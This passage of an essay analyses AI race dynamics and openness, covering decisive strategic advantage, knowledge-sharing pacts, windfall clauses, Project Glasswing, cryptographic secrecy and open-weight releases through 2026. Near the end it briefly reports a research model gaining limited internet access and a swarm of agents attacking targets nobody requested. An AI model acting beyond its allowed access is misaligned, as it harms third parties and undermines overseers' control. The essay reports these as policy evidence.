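If the danger is as high as Gan assumes, slowing down is better even in the top row. At the racing pace in Gan's baseline, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by about 0.083, while ordinary deaths at 2.5% a year come to about 0.2% a month. The choice of whose lives count matters more if AI is fairly safe already, or if delay does little to make it safer.

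People now alive would also disagree among themselves, because the old and the ill lose more by waiting. Yet Haggstrom, who is 58, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. A forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that the best date overall depends on other important factors, and that Bostrom set aside the interests of future generations in his analysis.

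For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after researchers have the finished system to test. Openness would speed development but make the pause harder, because a lab with close rivals could lose its lead by waiting. So even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions and cares only about people now alive has a reason to want less openness near the end of development.

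### When a short lead becomes a decisive one

If research goes ten times faster, six months of it achieves what used to take five years. A six-month lead that is merely useful today could then be decisive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this idea to argue that one project might come to dominate even if AI improves gradually and many projects take part. The argument has three steps:

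1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.
3. Technology projects often lead by about a year, and one that uses everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own could extend its lead.

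No country ever got 30 years ahead. England tried to keep its industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for decades. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive lead at 30% or more, even in this gradual scenario.

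He later found a confusion in the third step between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. A project that hides its discoveries may get further ahead in ideas while its lead in time shrinks, because its rivals are also discovering things faster. The table gives an example.

| | Rival's new ideas per year | Leader's extra ideas | Lead in time | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
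| Before the speed-up | 100 | 50 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| Ten times faster, same extra ideas | 1,000 | 50 | 18 days | 0.5 |
| Ten times faster, ten times the extra ideas | 1,000 | 500 | 6 months | 5 |

A six-month lead is therefore worth five years only if the leader has built up ten times as many private ideas. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates using only its own engine, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leader's acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

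This correction did not change the estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough to be decisive, but Kokotajlo changed his mind about how hard such a lead would be to keep. He now thinks that if the leader makes only a small share of all discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

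A leader's advantage shrinks more when more of the speed-up comes from research everyone can read. The effect weakens if one project does much of the research itself and keeps it private. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive lead.

### Leaks, sales and coalitions

Leaks may not speed up as much as research does. Spying and job changes depend on people and institutions, so a secret that takes seven months to leak today might still take about that long when research is ten times faster. The secret would then protect nearly six years' worth of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo thinks this makes a decisive lead more likely than in past periods of rapid change, though he is unsure whether it outweighs the tendency of leads to shrink. AI could also speed up copying, and MiniMax's switch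 to a new Claude model within a day suggests that some copying is already fast. But this kind of copying, called distillation, works only on a model that outsiders can use.

Christiano expected a company that hoards its discoveries to go broke, but AI labs have partly avoided this by selling access to a model while keeping its design secret. Selling access also gives rivals outputs to train on. A lab could keep its best model's outputs from rivals by restricting that model to its own staff, as long as sales of an older model or money from investors covered its costs.

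The other projects could also form a coalition that shares discoveries among its members but not with the leader. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work well, because AI progress depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be just another project with a decisive lead, although it would probably be less frightening because far more people would be in charge. Publishing to everyone makes such a coalition impossible, since the leader can read the papers too. Sharing only with those who share in return should work better than open publication for stopping a secretive leader from pulling ahead.

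### When the best researcher is an unpublished model

Until recently, a lab that published its methods gave rivals most of what they needed to continue the work, apart from computers, data and skilled people. If AI does much of the research, rivals would also need a model as good as the leader's to keep pace. Suppose the leader's unreleased model triples its pace of research, while the best released model only doubles a rival's. After a year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 36 months at the old pace, and the rival has made 24 months' worth. The rival would need another six months to reach the point the leader had reached by then.

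If the leader published each finding promptly, its rival could keep up with the findings. But the leader would still have a faster way to produce new ones, and could pull ahead as soon as it stopped publishing. Having more computing power would widen this advantage. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could read every paper but run only about a tenth as many AI researchers to build on them. Releasing the weights of the model that does the research would narrow the gap more than publishing papers, but it would still favour whoever had the most computing power.

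In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that labs' own AI was speeding up their work perhaps noticeably, but not yet enough to change the competition. It expected this to change within a few years, and thought the gap could then widen even if differences in computing power stayed the same. It also noted that the leading labs could keep their best models private or offer them only to chosen customers, which would make distillation harder. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the speed-up may already be larger than Epoch AI judged.

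Epoch AI measured a four-month gap between the best closed and open-weight models, so followers are still fairly close to the models that labs release. But if a lab used a model internally for six months before releasing it, its real lead over the best open-weight model would be ten months. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a ten-month lead would equal more than eight years of progress at today's pace. Such a lead could also grow for months without appearing in any comparison of released models.

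## Sharing some things and withholding others

A lab that wants to keep its lead can still publish its safety tests, announce what its models can do, or promise outsiders part of its profits. These forms of openness affect rivals differently, so a lab has to decide on each one. Bostrom considered most of them separately in 2017 and reached different conclusions about them.

### What each kind of sharing does

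| What a developer shares | Likely effect on racing | Likely effect on peace | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Precautions cost every developer less time | Rivals have fewer accidents to fear | Clearly good, if little else leaks out with them |
| Plans, goals and governance | Rivals who like the goals feel less need to hurry | Builds trust | Generally welcome |
| Capability levels | Can calm rivals or spur them on | Fewer misjudgements, but some alarming news | Mixed |
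| Science and code | Brings rivals level and makes pausing harder | Makes it harder for one group to dominate | Costly near the end, less so early on |
| Model weights | Helps followers more than leaders | Spreads power, including to attackers | None given separately |
| Profits | Losing becomes more bearable | Rivals gain from one another's success | Desirable |

Part of the argument for sharing safety methods is that safety work may gain more from outside help than capability work does, as Bostrom suggests. A lab that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out because the model fails at its tasks, but it may not learn that it has overrated the model's safety until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders may also put more of their effort into safety, since they have less to gain from a faster product. The reverse could be true for an unusually conscientious lab, whose outside helpers might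 be less careful than its own staff.

Publishing safety methods can reveal other knowledge, though. To show that a new kind of training stops a model from lying, a lab may have to describe how it trains its models.

Openness about goals and governance favors projects with popular aims. But a lab with bad intentions can still publish appealing goals, so outsiders probably learn more from published rules on who can dismiss the chief executive than from a mission statement.

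Announcing capabilities helps society prepare, but it also shows a government when and where to step in if it wants to take over a project. Bostrom expects publishing science and code to make a takeover harder, because a government can't easily seize work that is spread across many countries. A lab could also tell only selected audiences what its models can do. Some would welcome this because they think wide public debate produces more anger than understanding, and they point to Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops. Others would reply that the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, chief executives and officials.

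Bostrom's reasoning about code applies only partly to model weights, because releasing weights spreads a finished system more than the knowledge of how to build the next one.

### Openness that a lab can end

The best policy on science and code may change over time. If advanced AI is still far off, most of what a lab publishes now would have spread anyway by the final stage, so publishing it now makes little difference. A lab could therefore publish freely for years and stop when the danger grows. But Bostrom points out that one of the main reasons for openness is to assure others that nobody will monopolise AI, and a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes gives them no such assurance.

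Suppose a rival gets a payoff of 50 if it races. If it holds back, it gets 60 if the leader shares its final system and nothing if the leader keeps it. Holding back is better only if the leader is more than five-sixths likely to share. Years of published papers do little to show that it will, because the leader gave up little by publishing them and would give up a great deal by sharing the final system. OpenAI's founders agreed within weeks of the lab's launch that they would later become less open, so their early papers were weak evidence of whether they would share a final system.

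A lab bound by a promise to publish everything would have to publish even a discovery that anyone could use to cause a disaster. Bostrom thinks early openness might become hard to reverse if it becomes a custom among researchers, but a custom strong enough to reassure rivals would also make it hard to withhold a dangerous result. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it doesn't commit the lab to doing the same with its next model.

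Developers might avoid this dilemma by sharing only some of their knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint, or by promising a share of the gains while keeping the science private.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines the first of these options. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't using it to build bombs.

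In their model, two states do AI research and one is several discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery might produce transformative AI, which would end the race. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.

The pact works as follows:

1. The laggard stops its research and leaves the breakthrough to the leader.
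2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones. A leader that is two discoveries ahead therefore stays two ahead.
3. The leader does not share anything when it makes the final discovery.
4. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to hand over a discovery, the pact ends and the two states compete from then on.

The leader shares some of its exclusive knowledge and is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tried.

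No court enforces the pact, so it lasts only if each side prefers it to a race. That preference can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. After the race, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's advantage | Does the laggard keep the pact? | Does the leader keep it? |
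|---|---|---|
| One discovery | No, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes |
| Two discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more | Yes | No, because it will probably win anyway |

Handing over a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, while losing the race instead of winning it would lower the payoff by 5. Sharing is therefore worthwhile for the leader if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because losing the race would harm it much less. Higher stakes can make this pact possible, whereas in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues a greater dislike of losing makes everyone less careful.

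The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a large enough gap prevents a race, and a laggard that is far behind may give up even without a pact. If it is very high, both states want to do their own research so much that the pact fails whatever the size of the gap. The narrow range in the table applies to values in between.

Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler, but the arrangement can unravel. Payments don't advance the laggard's research, so the gap grows until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and returns to research while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying earlier, and by the same reasoning neither side agrees to the deal in the first place. Sharing discoveries avoids this because it keeps the gap the same, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. In some cases,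 though, a payment works and sharing doesn't.

The pact can survive even if one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard that does research in secret has to leave its discoveries unused until it is ready to break the pact, and an accident would expose the secret research. The laggard does better not to cheat this way if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can agree on one transfer every few periods. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheated.

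In the model, each discovery is equally likely to be the final one. But in practice both states might come to believe that the breakthrough was near, which would give the lagging state a much stronger reason to cheat. The pact therefore looks most fragile late in the transition, when it would matter most.

Publishing everything would make such a pact harder to reach, because a leader that gives its discoveries to everyone has little left to trade for restraint. Leaks weaken the pact for the same reason. In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, about four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's work even without an agreement, so the follower would gain less by promising to stop.

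### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and all members agreed to help one another with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only stopped the spread of weapons. Other countries refused to accept permanent inferiority without getting something in return, so the superpowers added the civilian provisions.

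The gap between the two groups may have been about the right size for a bargain. In 1958, American intelligence judged several countries capable of developing nuclear weapons within a decade. Those countries were close enough to worry the superpowers, but most countries were far enough behind to find civilian help attractive. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

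It is less clear that the exchange of technology explains this. Stafford and Trager report that Dane Swango rejects their reading of the treaty, because the United States had not committed itself in 1968 to helping members and did help some countries that stayed outside. Allies' nuclear weapons also protected some countries. Several studies find that countries which receive civilian help are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join such agreements before receiving help.

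The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways too. The superpowers already had the bomb when they offered to share civilian technology, so they couldn't lose the race to build it by sharing. Civilian and military nuclear work also overlap only in part. A country with a power reactor still needs weapons-grade material to build a bomb, and inspectors can look for the plants that make it. In the AI model, every discovery the leader hands over is a step towards transformative AI itself. A laggard that leaves the pact after ten transfers is ten discoveries closer to the breakthrough, even though it is no closer to the leader than when it joined. A real agreement would need to share something valuable, such as medical systems or safety methods, that does less to advance the laggard towards the dangerous technology.

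### A share of the winnings

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the racing model, under which the winner donates part of its profits to causes that the loser also values. This makes losing less bad, so all the firms have less reason to cut safety.

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5, which means that a rival's win is worth half as much to a firm as its own. Suppose also that they value donated money at 60% of money they keep. Bova and colleagues would say that their "donation enmity" is 0.4. If the winner donates half of a prize of 1, the payoffs are:

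- The winner gets 0.5 from what it keeps and 0.3 from what it donates, or 0.8 in all.
- The loser gets 0.25 from the rival's half and the same 0.3 from the donations, or 0.55 in all.

A firm that loses the race now forfeits 0.25 out of 0.8, or 31%, instead of half. The firms therefore choose their safety levels as if their enmity were 0.31. In general, if *e* is enmity, *d* is donation enmity and τ is the share that the firms pledge, the effective enmity is *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). When all firms can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the effective enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

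The table applies the formula to these two firms, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. The last column gives what each firm can expect before it knows who will lead.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| Half | 0.31 | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| Three-quarters | 0.18 | 8.7% | 0.582 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.600 |

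In this example, pledging half makes the race safer but leaves the firms very slightly worse off, while pledging everything benefits them, so they might reject a moderate clause but accept a complete one. They would refuse even a complete clause if their donation enmity were above about 0.42. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to lose without one.

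Making the clause take effect only if all firms sign could encourage them to join, because no firm would give up profits while its rivals kept theirs. Making the winner pay is harder. A winner that has pledged everything would get a payoff of 1 by breaking its promise and 0.6 by keeping it, and its AI might make it too powerful for any court to compel. If all the firms expect a 50% chance that the winner will have to pay, a full pledge works only as well as a half pledge, and the chance of disaster is 14.8% instead of zero.

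A firm may also want to withdraw from the clause before the race ends. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely do so after learning one another's capabilities. But under their own conditions, a leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without a clause only loses money by staying. The leader is that far ahead in 56% of races in this example. Firms would therefore have to sign early and make withdrawal difficult. Bostrom suggests that developers could own stock in one another, which would give each a claim on the winner's profits before anyone has won. That claim depends less on the winner's generosity, but it still needs a legal system that the winner can't ignore.

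### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried another kind of selective sharing in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. On 7 April it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access.

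Withholding the model gave the defenders a few months. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first, so attackers didn't necessarily gain them at once, but the defenders' head start now depended on two companies' restraint instead of one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in this field, which would put a freely available equivalent of the first model at around October or November.

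Defenders seem to have repaired little in that time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings, but only 15 of the fixes, dated from September onwards. VulnCheck sells information about such flaws, and its count may miss repairs that nobody recorded or that partners made in private code. Some reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

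Anthropic said in May that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. An industry letter in August, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), urged companies to use this "defenders' window". But if repairs continue at the recorded pace, most of the flaws will remain unrepaired when the window ends, whether it lasts six months or several years. Having more people to check and install repairs would probably help more than keeping the flaws secret for longer.

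### When several labs find the same secret

Keeping a discovery secret is harder if other labs can make the same discovery independently. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google also made progress, though less. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been discussing the matter privately with the US government since the summer.

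On 2 December the government publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers and lacks these weaknesses. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration had also asked the labs to pause this research, partly because it feared China might steal it. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, disputes such reports.

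The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so slowing honest researchers won't stop hostile ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her argument. Both labs cited it to defend continuing their research. Goldwasser also argues that people can trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. If the labs' methods stay secret for long, outside experts will find it harder to check whether other systems have similar weaknesses.

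Anthropic does publish some work of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication gave attackers nothing to exploit at the time. The company kept the later findings secret because they weakened encryption that people still relied on.

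The government and the labs kept the existence of these weaknesses quiet for several months. They could hardly have kept it quiet much longer, because everyone has to change their encryption to fix the problem, and rivals would infer from a sudden call to do so that there are weaknesses to find. The methods have to stay secret for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

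Suppose, for illustration, that five other labs each have a 5% chance per month of finding the same weaknesses. The chance that none of them has done so is 21% after six months and 5% after a year. The monthly figure is made-up, and it would rise as models improved. Secrecy can therefore last through the first part of the upgrade but probably not all of it. Upgrading also doesn't protect old messages, since an eavesdropper who recorded them under the weaker encryption could still decipher them once the method became known.

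## What open and closed releases since 2015 have shown

Since OpenAI's launch, developers have tried almost every degree of openness, from publishing a design that anyone could copy to keeping a model's size secret. If wide access favours peace, open releases should have made AI cheaper and more widely held, and developers of similar strength should have started trading with each other. If it favours racing, developers should have spent more, released sooner and weakened their safety commitments. Much of both has happened, but it is hard to tell which changes the releases caused and which only came after them.

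### From published research to secrecy

In June 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the design behind nearly every large language model since. OpenAI used it a year later in GPT-1 and released that model's code and weights. The paper is probably the clearest case of published research helping to create a competitor. But Google hurried to release a chatbot only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a closed product, in November 2022. Other labs were also working on attention, the transformer's central mechanism, so publication may have brought the rivalry forward by a year or two instead of creating it.

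OpenAI became secretive in steps. According to Björkegren, it released a smaller, weaker version of GPT-2 before the full one, then kept GPT-3's weights and training procedures to itself. It said it was worried about harm, such as influence campaigns. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began at about the time the models became worth selling. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training method. Ilya Sutskever, who in 2016 had defended publication as useful for recruitment, now expected that within a few years everybody would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

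The largest increases in spending came after the leading labs had closed their models, which suggests that openness was not the main cause of racing. A defender of the racing argument could reply that other companies were giving models away by then.

### Meta opens its models, then closes one

Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta tried at first to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

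In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta released its models openly because it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and that it lost little by doing so because its business did not rely on selling access to models. Habibi gives much the same explanation for why large technology companies are more open than others. This explanation also implies that a company will stay open only as long as openness suits it. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Xu and colleagues note that on 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and paid developer access, without downloadable weights.

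Meta still says it wants superintelligence distributed widely. But anyone who had relied on Meta's openness to keep the balance of power could not make the company stay open. Bostrom saw this weakness in openness that a lab can end.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a company only briefly, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. American investors reacted to R1 by selling Nvidia's shares. On 27 January, Sam Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later he said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. The US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese open models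 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

Altman's remark is unusually direct evidence that an open release made a rival hurry, because he set the timetable and named the cause himself. It may also have been partly for show, since a chief executive with nervous investors has reason to sound energetic. Releasing a finished model sooner is also different from doing research faster.

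The boom in spending began before R1. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, on 21 January, the day after R1 appeared and too soon to be a response.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted the world to build on AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Two days later the company released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. OpenAI was therefore competing with Chinese developers for users of free models without giving up its lead.

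### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Free models became a more serious commercial threat in 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they think two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

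A White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In June the government had also restricted Claude Fable 5, a closed model, in an order that The Next Web describes as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. So the government was worried about powerful models, whether open or closed.

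Fear of a ban on open models prompted Nvidia's public letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open models lower prices, spread the gains from AI and free customers from dependence on one supplier, and that policymakers should keep "the frontier plural". It acknowledges that nobody can control weights after their release, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is close to one OpenAI's founders made in 2015. The letter treats competition between developers as good and doesn't discuss whether it might make them careless.

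Twenty-five companies and groups first signed the open letter urging U.S. support for open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and had the most to gain from a crackdown. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI as a signatory. Google joined within three days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives the total as 235 companies by 2 August. Some signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Wider use of open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) observes. Meta also signed, three months after launching its closed model.

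Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply on 27 July, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about criminals who use them. He asked for three other measures:

- Tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China.
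- Action against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States, and he thought releasing model weights was irrelevant to that risk. In his view, the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trained in secret and gave only to the army. He also doubted the letter's claim about defenders, especially when it came to biological weapons.

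The US government debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The episode gives limited support to the peace argument. Near-equality between American and Chinese developers did not lead to open conflict, but it led to accusations of theft and threats of sanctions rather than the trading relationship Hanson had in mind.

### How far behind the open models are

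*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent measurement of the gap between open and closed models. For each open model, it counts the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
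| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, was 93 days behind.

The gap between open and closed models has not closed steadily. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7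 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open model in that field.

Followers have therefore stayed within a few months of the leaders for more than two years. This fits the first step of the peace argument, that developers can stay close together. But distillation and hiring may explain it just as well as open releases do. Raschka's figures also exclude the labs' unreleased models.

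The most capable models come from a few companies, which keep them closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google close behind. Many more developers rank below these three. Mozilla found open models in fifth to eighth place on a different index in September, and The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, estimated in November 2025 that China and the United States each had about 20 labs releasing high-quality open models.

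Openness seems to have added far more second-rank labs than leading ones. In the racing models, a team adds to the danger only if it has some chance of winning, so under those models the danger is smaller than one would expect from a count of 40 labs. But a lab three months behind would have a chance if the leaders stopped for long.

### Lower prices and larger budgets

Falling prices are the best evidence for the peace argument's claim that access will be wide. According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by half roughly every eight months. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

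Open releases probably caused some of the fall in prices, because any company with enough hardware can run a free model and undercut its developer. Cheaper ways of running models would have lowered prices anyway. Prices may not keep falling everywhere. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first such rise by a developer of open models. Access to a model also doesn't guarantee good use of it. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach working products. The most common obstacle was the cost of computing.

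Spending has meanwhile kept growing, which is consistent with the racing argument. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reported in October that they planned to invest as much as $740 billion in 2026. These totals are a poor measure of racing because the same data centres train new models and serve customers, and widespread use of cheap AI would require a great many data centres even if no developers were racing. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

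### Safety commitments under pressure

Testing time would be a better measure, but labs rarely publish it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. That month, OpenAI also revised its safety policy to let it relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

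In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Scott Alexander had used much the same argument about Dr. Amoral as a reason not to share research.

These changes fit the racing argument better than the spending does, because both companies mentioned what their competitors might do. But the changes do not show that openness was to blame, because the competitors most likely to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic were each other and Google, and all three companies kept their best models closed.

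OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August 2026. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Close competition evidently didn't make pausing impossible, but both pauses were shorter than the smallest lag in Raschka's table, so they put little of OpenAI's position at risk.

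### Attempts to slow everyone at once

By the summer, many people inside the labs wanted outside help to slow down. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Sutskever, and said they were worried about competitive pressure combined with faster progress.

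Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

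1. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

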